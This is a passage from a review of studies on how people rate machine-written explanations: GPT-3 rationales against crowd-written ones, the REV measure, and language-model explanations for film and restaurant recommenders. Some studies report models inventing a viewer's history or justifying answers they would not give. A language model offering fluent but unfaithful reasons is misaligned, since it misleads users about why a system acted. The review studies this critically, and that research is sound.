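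This makes it harder to say how close the generator came to human quality. Suppose an exemplary human reason scores 4.5 beside a focused-view rationale that scores 3.5, and 4.2 beside a complete-view rationale that scores 3.8. The gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, but half of that change comes from the lower score for the same human text. In the actual experiment, the gap was also significantly smaller for the complete view, partly for this reason. Showing each reason alone would have avoided the problem but required more videos or more people, and participants in a trial run had tired after five videos.

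In a second study, another 65 people compared the two versions side by side for the same moves and said which style made them more confident in the agent. They also said which they would want from a companion robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected but not wrong. More people chose the complete view on all three questions, by 48 to 15 for confidence, 46 to 17 for mistakes and 45 to 18 for unexpected behavior.

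Every participant named detail and clarity as the main difference. Many liked the complete view because it seemed to show planning ahead, and one said knowing the plan would help them catch mistakes early. After a failure, people wanted enough detail to fix the problem, although some thought shorter reasons would make it easier to find the faulty step.

Ehsan and colleagues were encouraged that people who knew nothing about the design noticed that one version took in "the entire picture". People clearly preferred that version's fuller reasons, but some also wrongly concluded that the agents differed in skill. One participant said that the agent with the focused view "thinks more simply and is prone to mistakes", although both versions accompanied identical moves. Only the program writing the reasons had a wider view, and the frog was no better at avoiding cars.

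Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, generated explanations without collecting human reasons. They fitted a decision tree, a branching set of simple rules, to an agent's observed behavior. For each move, they gave a language model the rules that led to it and asked for an explanation in ordinary language. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, they examined moves that could have served either of two strategies. For agents that put exploration first, an expert found that the explanations identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases when the model was given the rules and in none when it wasn't. People preferred these explanations to the alternatives and also predicted the agent's future actions more accurately after reading them. The Frogger study did not include this kind of test of understanding.

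In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues had seventy people watch an agent fail to make coffee in a game world. Participants then named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that could have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. People who also saw images of what the agent had expected to find did significantly better. The researchers measured satisfaction and trust separately, and both rose as well. The explanations were pictures, so the result does not show that written reasons would help in the same way. One of the researchers, Mark Riedl, had also worked on the Frogger study and on the GPT-3 study described next.

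### GPT-3 against crowd workers

By 2021, a general-purpose language model could write explanations after seeing a handful of examples. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on two tasks. One used multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The other asked whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Crowd workers had already written explanations of the correct answers, collected in the datasets CoS-E and ECQA (everyday questions) and e-SNLI (sentence pairs).

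The researchers gave GPT-3 between 8 and 24 worked examples, then a new question with its correct answer, and had it write an explanation. For 250 questions in each dataset, three crowd workers compared GPT-3's explanation with the human one and chose the better of the two or called it a tie. The instructions told them to treat the answer as correct even if they disagreed, because the researchers had found in pilot work that it was hard to judge explanations fairly when they disagreed with the answer. This made the ratings cleaner, but it also meant that raters were choosing the better justification for an answer they already had and did not have to decide on the answer themselves.

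In the first round, the worked examples came from the crowd-written datasets. The researchers then replaced them with explanations they wrote themselves and repeated the comparison.

| Human explanations | Examples given to GPT-3 | Human preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd-written | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | Crowd-written | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | 0.2 |
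| e-SNLI | Crowd-written | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% | 0.3 |
| CoS-E | Researcher-written | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | Researcher-written | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 0.4 |
| e-SNLI | Researcher-written | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 0.2 |

When raters compared GPT-3's two sets of explanations directly, they preferred those based on the researchers' better examples on every dataset, by 79.6% to 6.9% for CoS-E, 74.7% to 15.9% for ECQA and 42.4% to 30.8% for e-SNLI. With examples from CoS-E, GPT-3 had reproduced a misspelled phrase that recurs in the dataset. The first round's results therefore partly reflected the quality of the examples.

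Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that, with good examples, GPT-3's explanations were at least as good as the human ones more than half the time on all three datasets. For e-SNLI, the share is 50.4%, and that includes ties. Excluding ties, raters preferred the human explanations by about 55% to 45%.

### How a weak baseline produces a win

GPT-3's most impressive result, winning 78.9% of comparisons against CoS-E, owes much to the weakness of CoS-E's explanations. CoS-E and ECQA both contain human-written explanations of answers to the same everyday questions, and in the second round the researchers compared the same GPT-3 explanations with both. GPT-3 won only 45.7% of comparisons against ECQA. Ignoring ties, its odds of winning were about 11 to 1 against CoS-E and roughly even against ECQA.

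Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, show how weak the CoS-E explanations are. For a question about where to find a cheap book, the explanation for the answer "discount store" is "discount shop retail shop". They sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations and found that 88% contained no background knowledge beyond the question and answer. In another test, raters compared a CoS-E explanation with a sentence that merely restated the question with its answer, and said which they would use to explain the answer to someone who lacked the necessary knowledge. They rejected both in 92 of 100 cases, chose the restatement in 5 and chose CoS-E in 3. ECQA was created to fix such problems, and its explanations beat similar restatements by 73 to 9.

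Raters can prefer an explanation to the CoS-E one even if it is uninformative. For the question "What is the result of applying for job?", with the answer "being employed", the CoS-E explanation was "being employed applying for job". GPT-3 wrote "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." This is grammatical but adds almost nothing to the question and answer. All three raters preferred it to the CoS-E explanation, and two also preferred it to the ECQA explanation, which at least mentioned the interview.

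Wiegreffe and colleagues also had raters judge each explanation on its own. One question was whether the explanation was acceptable. "No" counted as −1 and "yes" as 1, so an average of 0.5 means that about 75% of the answers were "yes".

| Explanations | Mean acceptability | Approximate share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions: GPT-3 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Everyday questions: ECQA | 0.1 | 55% |
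| Everyday questions: CoS-E | −0.9 | 5% |
| Sentence pairs: e-SNLI | 0.7 | 85% |
| Sentence pairs: GPT-3 | 0.0 | 50% |

These ratings differ from the pairwise choices. GPT-3 and ECQA did about equally well in direct comparison, but raters found GPT-3's explanations acceptable much more often. The design may have put ECQA at a disadvantage. Its explanations also argue against the wrong options, but the researchers had hidden those options from raters, who often said the explanations contained too much information. On the sentence pairs, GPT-3 came fairly close to e-SNLI in direct comparison, yet only about half of the ratings of its explanations were favorable. All three raters accepted 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for the everyday questions and 31.5% for the sentence pairs.

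Raters gave little weight to new information. Across all the explanations, acceptability had a rank correlation of 0.31 with good grammar, 0.22 with supporting the answer and only 0.05 with adding new information. A single overall rating hides these differences. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) criticizes simple preferences for the same reason and proposes ranking models separately on each quality.

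Wiegreffe and colleagues then had GPT-3 write five explanations per question and trained a second model on crowd workers' judgments to select the best. With this filter, GPT-3's share rose to 93.5% against CoS-E and 70.1% against ECQA, but only to 43.2% against e-SNLI. Some gain was to be expected from a filter trained on people's approval, but it was not purely cosmetic, since raters also found new information more often in the selected explanations. For the ECQA comparison, however, alpha was just 0.05, so raters hardly agreed on which questions were exceptions to GPT-3's lead.

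Wiegreffe and colleagues also had GPT-3 answer the everyday questions itself, and it got 50.8% right. Its explanations of the correct answers were equally acceptable whether or not it had chosen those answers. It could justify an answer it would not have given, which is one reason they advised against using its explanations in real products.

### Do people answer better after reading a rationale?

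People who already have the correct answer can't show whether an explanation would have helped them find it. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested this directly. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Five crowd workers answered each question, read a rationale that a model had written for its own answer, and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer at each stage and sorted the rationales into three groups:

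- Useful: the majority was wrong before reading the rationale and right afterwards.
- Not useful: the majority was wrong afterwards, whatever it had answered before.
- Unsure: the majority was right both times.

The rationales came from a version of GPT-3 and two smaller models, T5-3B and T5-Large.

| Questions | Model | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | GPT-3 | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
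| StrategyQA | T5-3B | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% |
| StrategyQA | T5-Large | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |
| OBQA | GPT-3 | 16.1% | 54.2% | 29.7% |
| OBQA | T5-3B | 14.9% | 50.6% | 34.5% |
| OBQA | T5-Large | 14.9% | 59.8% | 25.3% |

A model that answered well did not necessarily write useful rationales. On StrategyQA, T5-Large was the most accurate of the three models, at 67% against GPT-3's 60%, but it had the smallest share of useful rationales and the largest share of not useful ones. For individual questions, whether the model answered correctly was almost unrelated to how useful its rationale was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association was about 0.04 for StrategyQA and 0.02 for OBQA.

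These figures do not show whether the rationales helped overall, because the "not useful" group combines people who stayed wrong with people whom the rationale misled. After reading GPT-3's rationales, the majority answered 74.2% of the StrategyQA questions correctly. Before reading them, the majority could have answered anywhere from 53.9% to 79.7% correctly, so the net effect could be anything from a gain of 20.3 percentage points to a loss of 5.5.

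People also saw the rationale without a separate recommendation, so a rationale could count as useful because it revealed the right answer, or even if it was false. When asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s, people switched to the correct "yes" after reading that the movement began in the late 1600s.

Two further results suggest that rationales did more than give answers away. Useful rationales also helped people with related questions, including some where the correct answer was reversed. For example, after reading why the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, people had to say whether the Kremlin was bigger. Rationales in the "not useful" group often made people worse at related questions. GPT-3's rationales also increased agreement on StrategyQA answers, from an alpha of 0.18 before people read anything to 0.47, though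 people did not always agree on the right answer.

Joshi and colleagues also trained T5-Large to write rationales that helped other models with related questions. This raised its share of useful rationales from 15.1% to 17.0% and cut the "not useful" share from 44.1% to 40.2%. These gains are much smaller than those from the filter trained on approval, but the tasks and methods differ too much for a strict comparison.

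Later studies measure people's opinions of an explanation separately from its effects on them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a test that includes reasoning with planted errors, so researchers can compare how useful people find a format with how well they catch mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people rated how well explanations helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. Explanations generated independently of the AI's reasoning scored highest, and the reasoning itself scored lowest.

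### Supporting an answer without adding anything

One way for a rationale to be convincing but unhelpful is to repeat the question and answer in a confident sentence. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, devised an automatic measure that gives no credit for this. They first turn the question and answer into a plain statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then compare how strongly two trained language models favor the answer, one seeing only this restatement and the other seeing the rationale as well:

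REV = log P(answer | restatement and rationale) − log P(answer | restatement)

If the rationale raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47. A score of zero means that the rationale left the probability unchanged, and a negative score means that the rationale lowered it. Two earlier measures, which checked only whether a rationale helped a model predict the answer, gave high scores even to bare restatements.

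Chen and colleagues trained T5-Large on each dataset's human explanations and had it explain the correct answers. On CoS-E, the model's rationales scored 0.41, higher than the 0.24 for the human explanations it was trained on. The researchers read examples and found that the model's rationales generally supported the answer but added little new information, while many of the human ones were uninformative or garbled. On e-SNLI, both scores were close to zero, at 0.01 for the model and 0.08 for people, because most explanations followed a template such as "A implies B". On ECQA, where the human explanations were better, the model scored 0.78 and people 0.79. The lack of information in the model's explanations seems to come largely from the training examples. GPT-3's explanations had similarly improved when researchers gave it better examples.

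A rationale can get a high REV score even when the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues scored the rationales that Google's LaMDA and a later version of GPT-3 wrote before answering everyday questions. GPT-3 got 77% of the answers right and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's rationales had the higher average score, 0.99 compared with 0.92 for GPT-3's. For both models, rationales for wrong answers scored about as well as rationales for right ones.

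## Film recommendations explained from the model or from viewing history

By 2024, researchers were testing language models on recommendations themselves. They usually compared the models' texts with templates, which are fixed sentences whose blanks software fills with a film and some of its features. Sasai (2025), in *LLM-generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, summarises a study by Lubos and colleagues in which 97 people compared templates with texts by Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and could also choose neither. The participants clearly preferred the model's texts and rated them higher on almost every question.

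One template recommended *Legends of the Fall* because the viewer liked four genres and because the film resembled others they had enjoyed. Llama 2's version named three of the genres, outlined the plot and praised the film's "sweeping landscapes and emotional depth". It ran to 68 words, compared with the template's 34, and wrongly described two brothers instead of three. People who preferred it may have done so only because it included a synopsis.

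In *User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations*, Albert, Balfroid and colleagues report a smaller pilot with 25 AI researchers at a workshop. Their recommender followed links in a graph of films, genres and decades, so a template could show the link. One template recommended a *Hunger Games* film because, like *A Quiet Place*, it dated from the 2010s. Participants compared these templates with a language model's rewording of them and with text the model wrote from the graph. The text from the graph did best on all seven aims, mainly because participants found it more detailed and more pleasant to read. Scores varied widely, and Albert and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from so few people.

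In both studies, people saw the competing texts together and preferred the fuller one. *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) instead used a recommender simple enough to explain exactly and showed each participant only one kind of explanation.

### A viewer as a mixture of five types

*Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron, 2022) describes the method behind this recommender. Matrix factorisation approximates a large table of ratings, with a row for each film and a column for each viewer, by multiplying two smaller tables. The numbers in the smaller tables usually have no obvious meaning, but this method restricts them so that they can be interpreted. One table holds the ratings that a few imaginary types of viewer would give every film, on the same 1-to-5 scale as the real ratings. The other shows how closely each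 real viewer resembles each type, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

Manderlier and colleagues used five types. The names below are theirs, and the numbers are invented for one viewer and *A Quiet Place*.

| Viewer type | Weight for this viewer | Type's rating of the film | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Enthusiast | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Thought Provoker | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
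| Nostalgic Visionary | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Thrill Seeker | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Dark Explorer | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 4.1 |

The predicted rating is 4.1. It is a weighted average of numbers between 1 and 5, so it can never fall outside the scale. The table also shows that the Thrill Seeker and the Thought Provoker contribute 3.2 of the 4.1 points.

The types are more open to dispute than the arithmetic. The method finds them by fitting ratings, without using plots or genres. A language model then received every film's title, genres and predicted rating for each type, and described the type in at most 100 words. The researchers chose five types as a compromise between accuracy and a useful variety. On ratings kept back for testing, the typical error was 0.83 stars with three types, 0.85 with five and 0.89 with ten. Different sets of types can sometimes fit the same ratings equally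 well, so Vu Thanh and colleagues worked out conditions under which only one set does.

### Is a film the viewer liked the wrong reason?

A language model could ignore the types and write that *A Quiet Place* has the same suspense as *Gone Girl*, which the viewer rated highly. Manderlier and colleagues consider this kind of reason easy to understand but unfaithful, because the recommender's calculation doesn't compare the two films.

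The viewer's past ratings do matter indirectly, because the weights come from them. Suppose that without the high rating for *Gone Girl*, the viewer's weight on the Thrill Seeker would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the weight on the Epic Enthusiast would rise from 0.1 to 0.3. The prediction for *A Quiet Place* would then be:

(0.3 × 3) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.1 × 2) + (0.2 × 5) + (0.1 × 4) = 3.7

The recommender generally considered only films with a predicted rating of at least 4, so *A Quiet Place* would drop out of consideration. In this case *Gone Girl* was one of the causes, although the written reason would still be wrong about how it mattered. The language model had no way of knowing which films had mattered, so it could name a real cause only by luck. It received only the films the viewer had rated 4 or 5, although low ratings also shape the weights.

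Chance also affected which films were recommended, so a complete explanation would have to mention it, but none of the explanations did. To avoid giving everyone the same few films, the researchers drew three at random from up to 20 candidates, with probabilities proportional to the predicted ratings. A film predicted at 4.8 was therefore only about 1.17 times as likely to be drawn as one predicted at 4.1. The draw raised the number of different films recommended from 56 to 95, out of 100.

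### Four groups, one kind of explanation each

At the University of Mons in Belgium, 440 students and staff each rated 10 films picked at random from a list of 100 popular ones. The researchers added these ratings to a much larger set from MovieLens and trained the recommender on the combined ratings of 135,616 people. They divided the participants evenly into four groups. In the second stage, 326 people each judged three films recommended to them, for a total of 978 evaluations.

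One group saw the film and a synopsis. The other three also saw an explanation in French, at most two sentences long, by a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. What the model received differed by group:

- **Model-based:** the viewer types, their weights and an outline of how the recommender combines them.
- **History-based:** the titles and genres of the recommended film and of films the participant had rated highly.
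- **Combined:** both sets of information.

A model-based explanation recommended *Jurassic Park* for its visuals and its "mix of epic action and deeper reflections on human ambition". A history-based explanation compared *Iron Man* to *Gone Girl* and *Batman* and recommended it to people who liked *Thor*.

All participants rated the film on a five-point scale. The three groups given explanations also used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with seven statements. Two concerned transparency, that is, whether the explanation helped the participant understand why the system had recommended the film and broadly how the system worked. Two were about effectiveness, and there was one each for persuasion, trust and satisfaction.

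Manderlier and colleagues showed the explanations to separate groups because, they argue, asking people to compare explanations implies that some must be better than others and can't show whether any of them has value on its own. The Frogger experiment supports this concern, since the same human-written reasons scored lower when shown beside fuller ones. Separate groups are also closer to ordinary use, because a film service normally shows a viewer one reason at a time.

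Comparing ratings from separate groups is less sensitive than asking people to choose directly, because generous and harsh raters end up in different groups and add noise. People with nothing to compare may also settle on "somewhat agree", and the median answer was indeed 4 in every group on every question. A side-by-side test might well have found a clearer winner, but it would have answered a different question: which explanation people would choose if offered several.

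### What differed, and by how much

The researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings together and checks whether the groups' ranks differ more than expected by chance. When the ranks did, the researchers used a second test to compare the groups two at a time.

| Question | p-value across groups | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the film | 0.643 | None |
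| Understand why the system recommended it | 0.041 | History-based above model-based |
| Understand how the system works | 0.027 | History-based above model-based |
| Can make an informed decision | 0.001 | Both single-source kinds above combined |
| Can tell whether I would like it | 0.008 | History-based above combined |
| More likely to watch it | 0.208 | None |
| Trust the system more | 0.078 | None |
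| Satisfied with the explanation | 0.001 | Both single-source kinds above combined |

Every significant difference was negligible or small as measured by Cliff's delta. By the usual convention, a delta below about 0.33 is small and one below about 0.15 is negligible. Delta would be 0.15 if history-based ratings were higher in 40% of pairs, lower in 25% and tied in the rest.

Explanations made no detectable difference to how much people liked the films. Manderlier and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations do not bias opinions of what the system recommends. But many participants had probably already seen films as famous as *Forrest Gump* and *Jurassic Park*, and a two-sentence explanation can hardly change an opinion formed by watching the film. People who received explanations tended to agree that the explanations made them more likely to watch the films, but there is no baseline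 for comparison because the group without explanations could not answer that question.

The statistical analysis also treats each person's three evaluations as independent, which they probably aren't. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6, and dividing the test statistics by 1.6 gives a rough correction. The p-values for the two transparency statements then rise to about 0.14 and 0.11, so neither is significant. Those for informed decisions and satisfaction rise only to about 0.02 and 0.01. The true correlation could be lower, but even at 0.1 both transparency results would be borderline.

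The combined explanations did worse, possibly because the films they mentioned seemed unrelated to the recommended one, as several participants commented. Participants also rated history-based explanations as more transparent. That result has attracted more interest because it seems to show that people prefer an unfaithful reason to a faithful one, but the evidence for it is weaker.

### Unfaithful against faithful, or specific against vague?

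Manderlier and colleagues call the transparency difference "somewhat counterintuitive" and conclude that the most truthful explanations are not always the most effective in users' eyes. But even if the difference is real, their model-based explanations had little chance of seeming transparent. The researchers instructed the language model to explain the film's appeal "without mentioning matrix factorization or user type weightings", describe broad trends, avoid linking the film to a single type, and spark curiosity.

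The sentence about *Jurassic Park* followed these instructions. It reads like advertising for the film and doesn't mention the viewer's tastes, similar viewers or any calculation. Some participants said that a model-based explanation interested them more than the synopsis, but many found these texts vague, and their comments suggested that the same wording could fit any film or any user. The label "model-based" refers to the information the language model received, very little of which appeared in the explanations.

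A history-based explanation at least named films that the participant had recently rated. It also implied that the system looks for films similar to the ones the participant liked. This was wrong, but participants couldn't tell, because they never saw the weights or the types. When asked whether a text helped them understand how the system works, they could reasonably rate the history-based explanation higher than the *Jurassic Park* sentence.

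The ratings therefore compare a specific but unfaithful explanation with a vague one that was faithful mainly in where its information came from, so they can't show which kind people would prefer if both were equally specific. Length may also have affected the ratings, since the three published examples of history-based explanations average about 43 words in English translation, and the three model-based ones about 26.

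References to a person's own tastes seem to raise ratings in other studies too. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha ran an experiment with 759 people, which also covered films and used separate groups. A language model wrote all the explanations, and those that drew on a person's viewing history met people's needs better than generic ones.

Oshchepkov and Tommasel's *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* included a recommender that ranked films only by popularity. Template explanations that cited a film's broad appeal averaged 1.92 out of 5 for transparency. Explanations of the same recommendations from a language model given the user's profile and recent viewing averaged 3.51, even though the recommender had not used that information. Another language model assigned the scores, so they are weak evidence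 about human readers, but people can also give high ratings to invented reasons.

### What a fairer comparison would need

A fairer experiment would use a model-based explanation that actually describes the model. For the viewer in the example, it could read: "Your ratings are closest to those of people who love fast thrillers and people who love dark psychological films. We expect both groups to rate *A Quiet Place* highly." This explanation contains no mathematics, and it would be false if the model's weights were different. The history-based explanation should be about the same length and explain the same unseen film.

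Researchers could add a placebo version that describes another viewer's types. To test whether participants understood the system, they could ask them which of their past ratings they would have to change to remove *A Quiet Place* from the candidates. The recommender can supply the correct answer.

*Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention* (Leng, Liu and Ruiz, 2026) came closer to such a comparison, using restaurants. Its recommender identifies which similar restaurants and which features most influenced a prediction, and the language model could cite only those. Each of 1,363 people saw a recommendation with no explanation or with one of four kinds, all between 60 and 68 words long, and answered on behalf of their closest friend. One of the other explanations cited features that had influenced a separate model, so it was not faithful to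 the actual recommender. The faithful explanation scored higher than that one on trust, persuasiveness and satisfaction. The two did not differ significantly on transparency, where faithfulness might be expected to help most.

The faithful explanation also had advantages unrelated to faithfulness. Participants first read about two restaurants their friend had liked. In the example that Leng and colleagues reproduce, this introduction mentioned chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere. The faithful explanation repeated all three, while the rival explanation mentioned free WiFi and kid-friendly options instead. Across all the restaurants, participants rated the match with their friend's interests at 5.82 out of 7 after the faithful explanation, 4.83 after the rival and 4.77 with no explanation. A plainer text, which said only that the restaurant resembled the two the friend already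 liked, scored 5.47. The rival may have scored poorly because it cited features that participants hadn't been told their friend wanted.

The researchers also chose the faithful text from several drafts by having a language model score each one on the same six qualities that participants later rated. They did not select the competing texts this way. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment compares whole methods of explanation, and they call for studies that vary the wording while keeping the content the same, and vice versa.

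## Ratings of explanations written without the facts

A language model can write a fluent reason for a recommendation even when it knows nothing about the viewer's tastes or the recommender. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had people rate such reasons and others written from real information. They mainly wanted to find out whether language models could stand in for human raters when a company has many possible explanations and can test only a few on people. The human raters gave the highest scores to explanations in which the model had made up claims about the viewer.

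### A true path and an invented history

The recommender in this experiment uses a knowledge graph, a network that links viewers to the films they have watched, and films to their actors, directors, genres, topics and decades. It starts at a viewer and follows links until it reaches a film the viewer has not seen. In one published example, the path ran from a viewer to *Interstellar*, which they had watched, then to the genre "drama film", and then to the recommended film, *Dark Water*. A sentence that reports this path is a faithful explanation because it describes how the recommender reached the film. It may not be an appealing explanation, since a shared drama genre is a weak reason to recommend a ghost story to someone who watched *Interstellar*.

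Wardatzky and colleagues had one language model explain 989 recommendations for 100 viewers, using 18 different prompts for each recommendation. The prompts combined four kinds of information.

| Kind of information | What a prompt could contain |
|---|---|
| The user's expertise | Nothing, a lay user who occasionally watches films, or a user who broadly understands recommenders |
| Viewing history | Nothing, or up to 20 films the user had watched, with synopses |
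| The recommender | Nothing, or a description of the algorithm together with the path |
| Goal | Nothing, or an instruction to make the system more transparent to the user |

There were 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible prompt combinations. The researchers used 17 of these and added a baseline containing only the path.

Six of the 18 prompts included neither a viewing history nor a path. The instructions were still to explain the recommendation to the user, in as much detail as possible within a paragraph, and to output nothing else. The model made up which films the viewer had watched or which genre the viewer liked, although it could have described the film without mentioning the viewer. Two other models did the same when Wardatzky and colleagues tried them. The researchers had included these prompts on purpose because earlier research had found that model-written explanations can persuade people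 even when untrue.

For *A Quiet Place*, such a prompt might produce "You have enjoyed several tense thrillers lately, so try this story of a family that must live in silence." The description of the film is correct, but the claim about the viewer is made up, and a check against a film database would miss it. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, describes a similar problem in which an explanation presents true facts about an item as reasons, although nothing in the user's record suggests the user cares about them. Standard automatic checks often miss this problem because they focus on whether the facts are correct.

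Unsupported claims also appear when a system does have information about the user. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested six explanation systems on Amazon purchases. They broke each buyer's review into single statements, such as "the material feels cheap", and checked how many of the statements in a generated explanation the review supported. On average, the review supported 4% to 33% of the statements, depending on the system and the type of product. The same systems nevertheless scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Buyers don't mention everything they like in a review, so some of the unsupported statements may have been true.

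### What 216 people preferred

For the human study, Wardatzky and colleagues chose five of the 18 prompts and 20 explanations from each. They recruited 234 people on Prolific and excluded 18 who failed an attention check. Each of the remaining 216 rated eight explanations from a single prompt, so each explanation received about 17 ratings.

Participants rated six statements from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully agree"). Five were about whether the explanation made the system more transparent, helped them understand why they saw the recommendation, convinced them to watch the film, satisfied them, and would help them notice wrong recommendations. The sixth was about whether the film was a high-quality recommendation that fitted their taste. The table shows the participants' mean rating over all six statements and the mean from 14 language models that rated the same explanations.

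| What the prompt contained | Mean from people | Mean from models |
|---|---|---|
| Lay user, transparency goal | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay user, viewing history, transparency goal | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay user, viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| Path only | 3.12 | 2.61 |

The model wrote the top-rated explanations from only the film, a description of the viewer as someone who watched films occasionally and didn't know how recommenders work, and an instruction to increase transparency. It had no information about how the system worked or what the viewer liked. The path explanations, the only ones in the study that reported how the recommender had reached the film, were rated lowest. In the other three conditions, the model had a real viewing history, but its account of how that history affected the recommendation was a guess, much like the history-based explanations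 that Manderlier and colleagues tested.

The top two rows give the clearest comparison because their prompts differ only in the viewing history. Adding a real history changed the mean rating from 3.63 to 3.57, a difference too small to mean much. People rated the invented explanations about as highly as those based on a real history, and probably could not tell them apart.

This is partly because the raters were judging explanations written for somebody else. The 14 models read a short scene that said it was Friday evening and they had recently watched three films, each with a synopsis. The human study had a similar design. Someone who knows only three films from a stranger's longer history can't tell whether "you have enjoyed several tense thrillers" is false. Even true references could look invented, because the model that wrote the explanations had up to 20 films to draw on. Wardatzky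 and colleagues acknowledge that the actual viewer would have noticed false claims more easily.

Outsiders are also poor at predicting what the recipient of an explanation will think of it. *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Recommendation Explanations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used data in which 39 people had rated about 2,500 explanations of films recommended to them. Two outside annotators rated the same texts, and the average of their ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the recipients' ratings. The correlation was 0.25 for transparency but 0.13 for whether the explanation matched the recipient's interests, which is the quality an invented history would harm. OpenAI's GPT-4 did about as well as the annotators, at 0.21.

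In the study by Wardatzky and colleagues, the statement about noticing wrong recommendations had the highest average rating, 3.78, and the one about persuasion had the lowest, 3.13. Participants felt that the explanations would help them catch the system's mistakes, yet they gave their best overall scores to texts that misdescribed the viewer. The study did not test how well they could catch mistakes.

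### Length and difficulty

The path explanations were also by far the shortest, at about 28 words in a single sentence. The longest of the 18 kinds averaged about 150 words. In the human study, longer and harder-to-read explanations tended to get higher ratings. Ratings had a rank correlation of 0.46 with word count and −0.31 with reading ease, a score that falls as words and sentences get longer.

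The correlation of 0.46 between length and rating could come largely from the difference between the path texts and everything else. Path texts made up 20 of the 100 explanations and were both short and unpopular. If those 20 were the shortest and lowest rated of all, and length made no difference among the other 80, the correlation would still be about 0.48. The observed correlation therefore doesn't show that adding words to an explanation raises its rating. Separate correlations within each condition would help to settle the question.

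The same problem affects the comparison between true and invented reasons. A path text differs from the top-rated ones in length, detail and tone as well as in truth, and 15 of the 20 explanations in each condition could be about different films from those in the other conditions. A fairer test would have given people a longer text built around the path. The writing model produced such texts from prompts that combined the path with a viewing history, but only the 14 model judges rated them. The judges scored them on average 0.25 points above the bare path, and generally below explanations written without information about the recommender. The writing model used the path and left out the rest of the history, so even these longer texts contained little about the viewer.

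People and model judges both gave higher transparency scores to texts from prompts that included an instruction to aim for transparency. In the top-rated condition, the model had no facts to disclose, so the instruction can only have made the text sound more informative about the system.

### Noise or taste?

People who saw the same explanations hardly agreed on them. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 across the five conditions, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The disagreement could come from noise, such as careless reading, or from real differences in what people want from an explanation. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers too often treat disagreement as error, even though a question may be subjective or have several plausible answers, and that discarding the variation loses information.

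Raters can also differ in how they use the scale. If one person rates three explanations 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, they agree completely on the order, but alpha counts every pair of ratings as a disagreement. Finally, alpha tends to be lower when the texts differ little in quality. All 20 explanations in a condition came from the same prompt, so their quality may not have varied much.

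Wardatzky and colleagues also compared how pairs of participants ranked the explanations. The average correlation was low, between 0.08 and 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.67 across pairs. Chance alone could produce about that much variation, because two people in the same condition would have had only about three explanations in common, and correlations between random rankings of three items have a standard deviation of about 0.64. The variation is therefore weak evidence that some pairs had similar tastes and others had opposite ones.

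Asking the same person twice is a better way to separate noise from taste. Suppose two people rate an explanation twice, a month apart. If one gives it a 2 both times and the other gives it a 5 both times, they really disagree. If each person's ratings jump between 2 and 5, the disagreement is mostly noise. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, in *Consistency is Key*, recommend measuring this consistency and find that language researchers rarely report it. Participants in the film study rated each explanation only once, so their disagreement could be either noise or taste.

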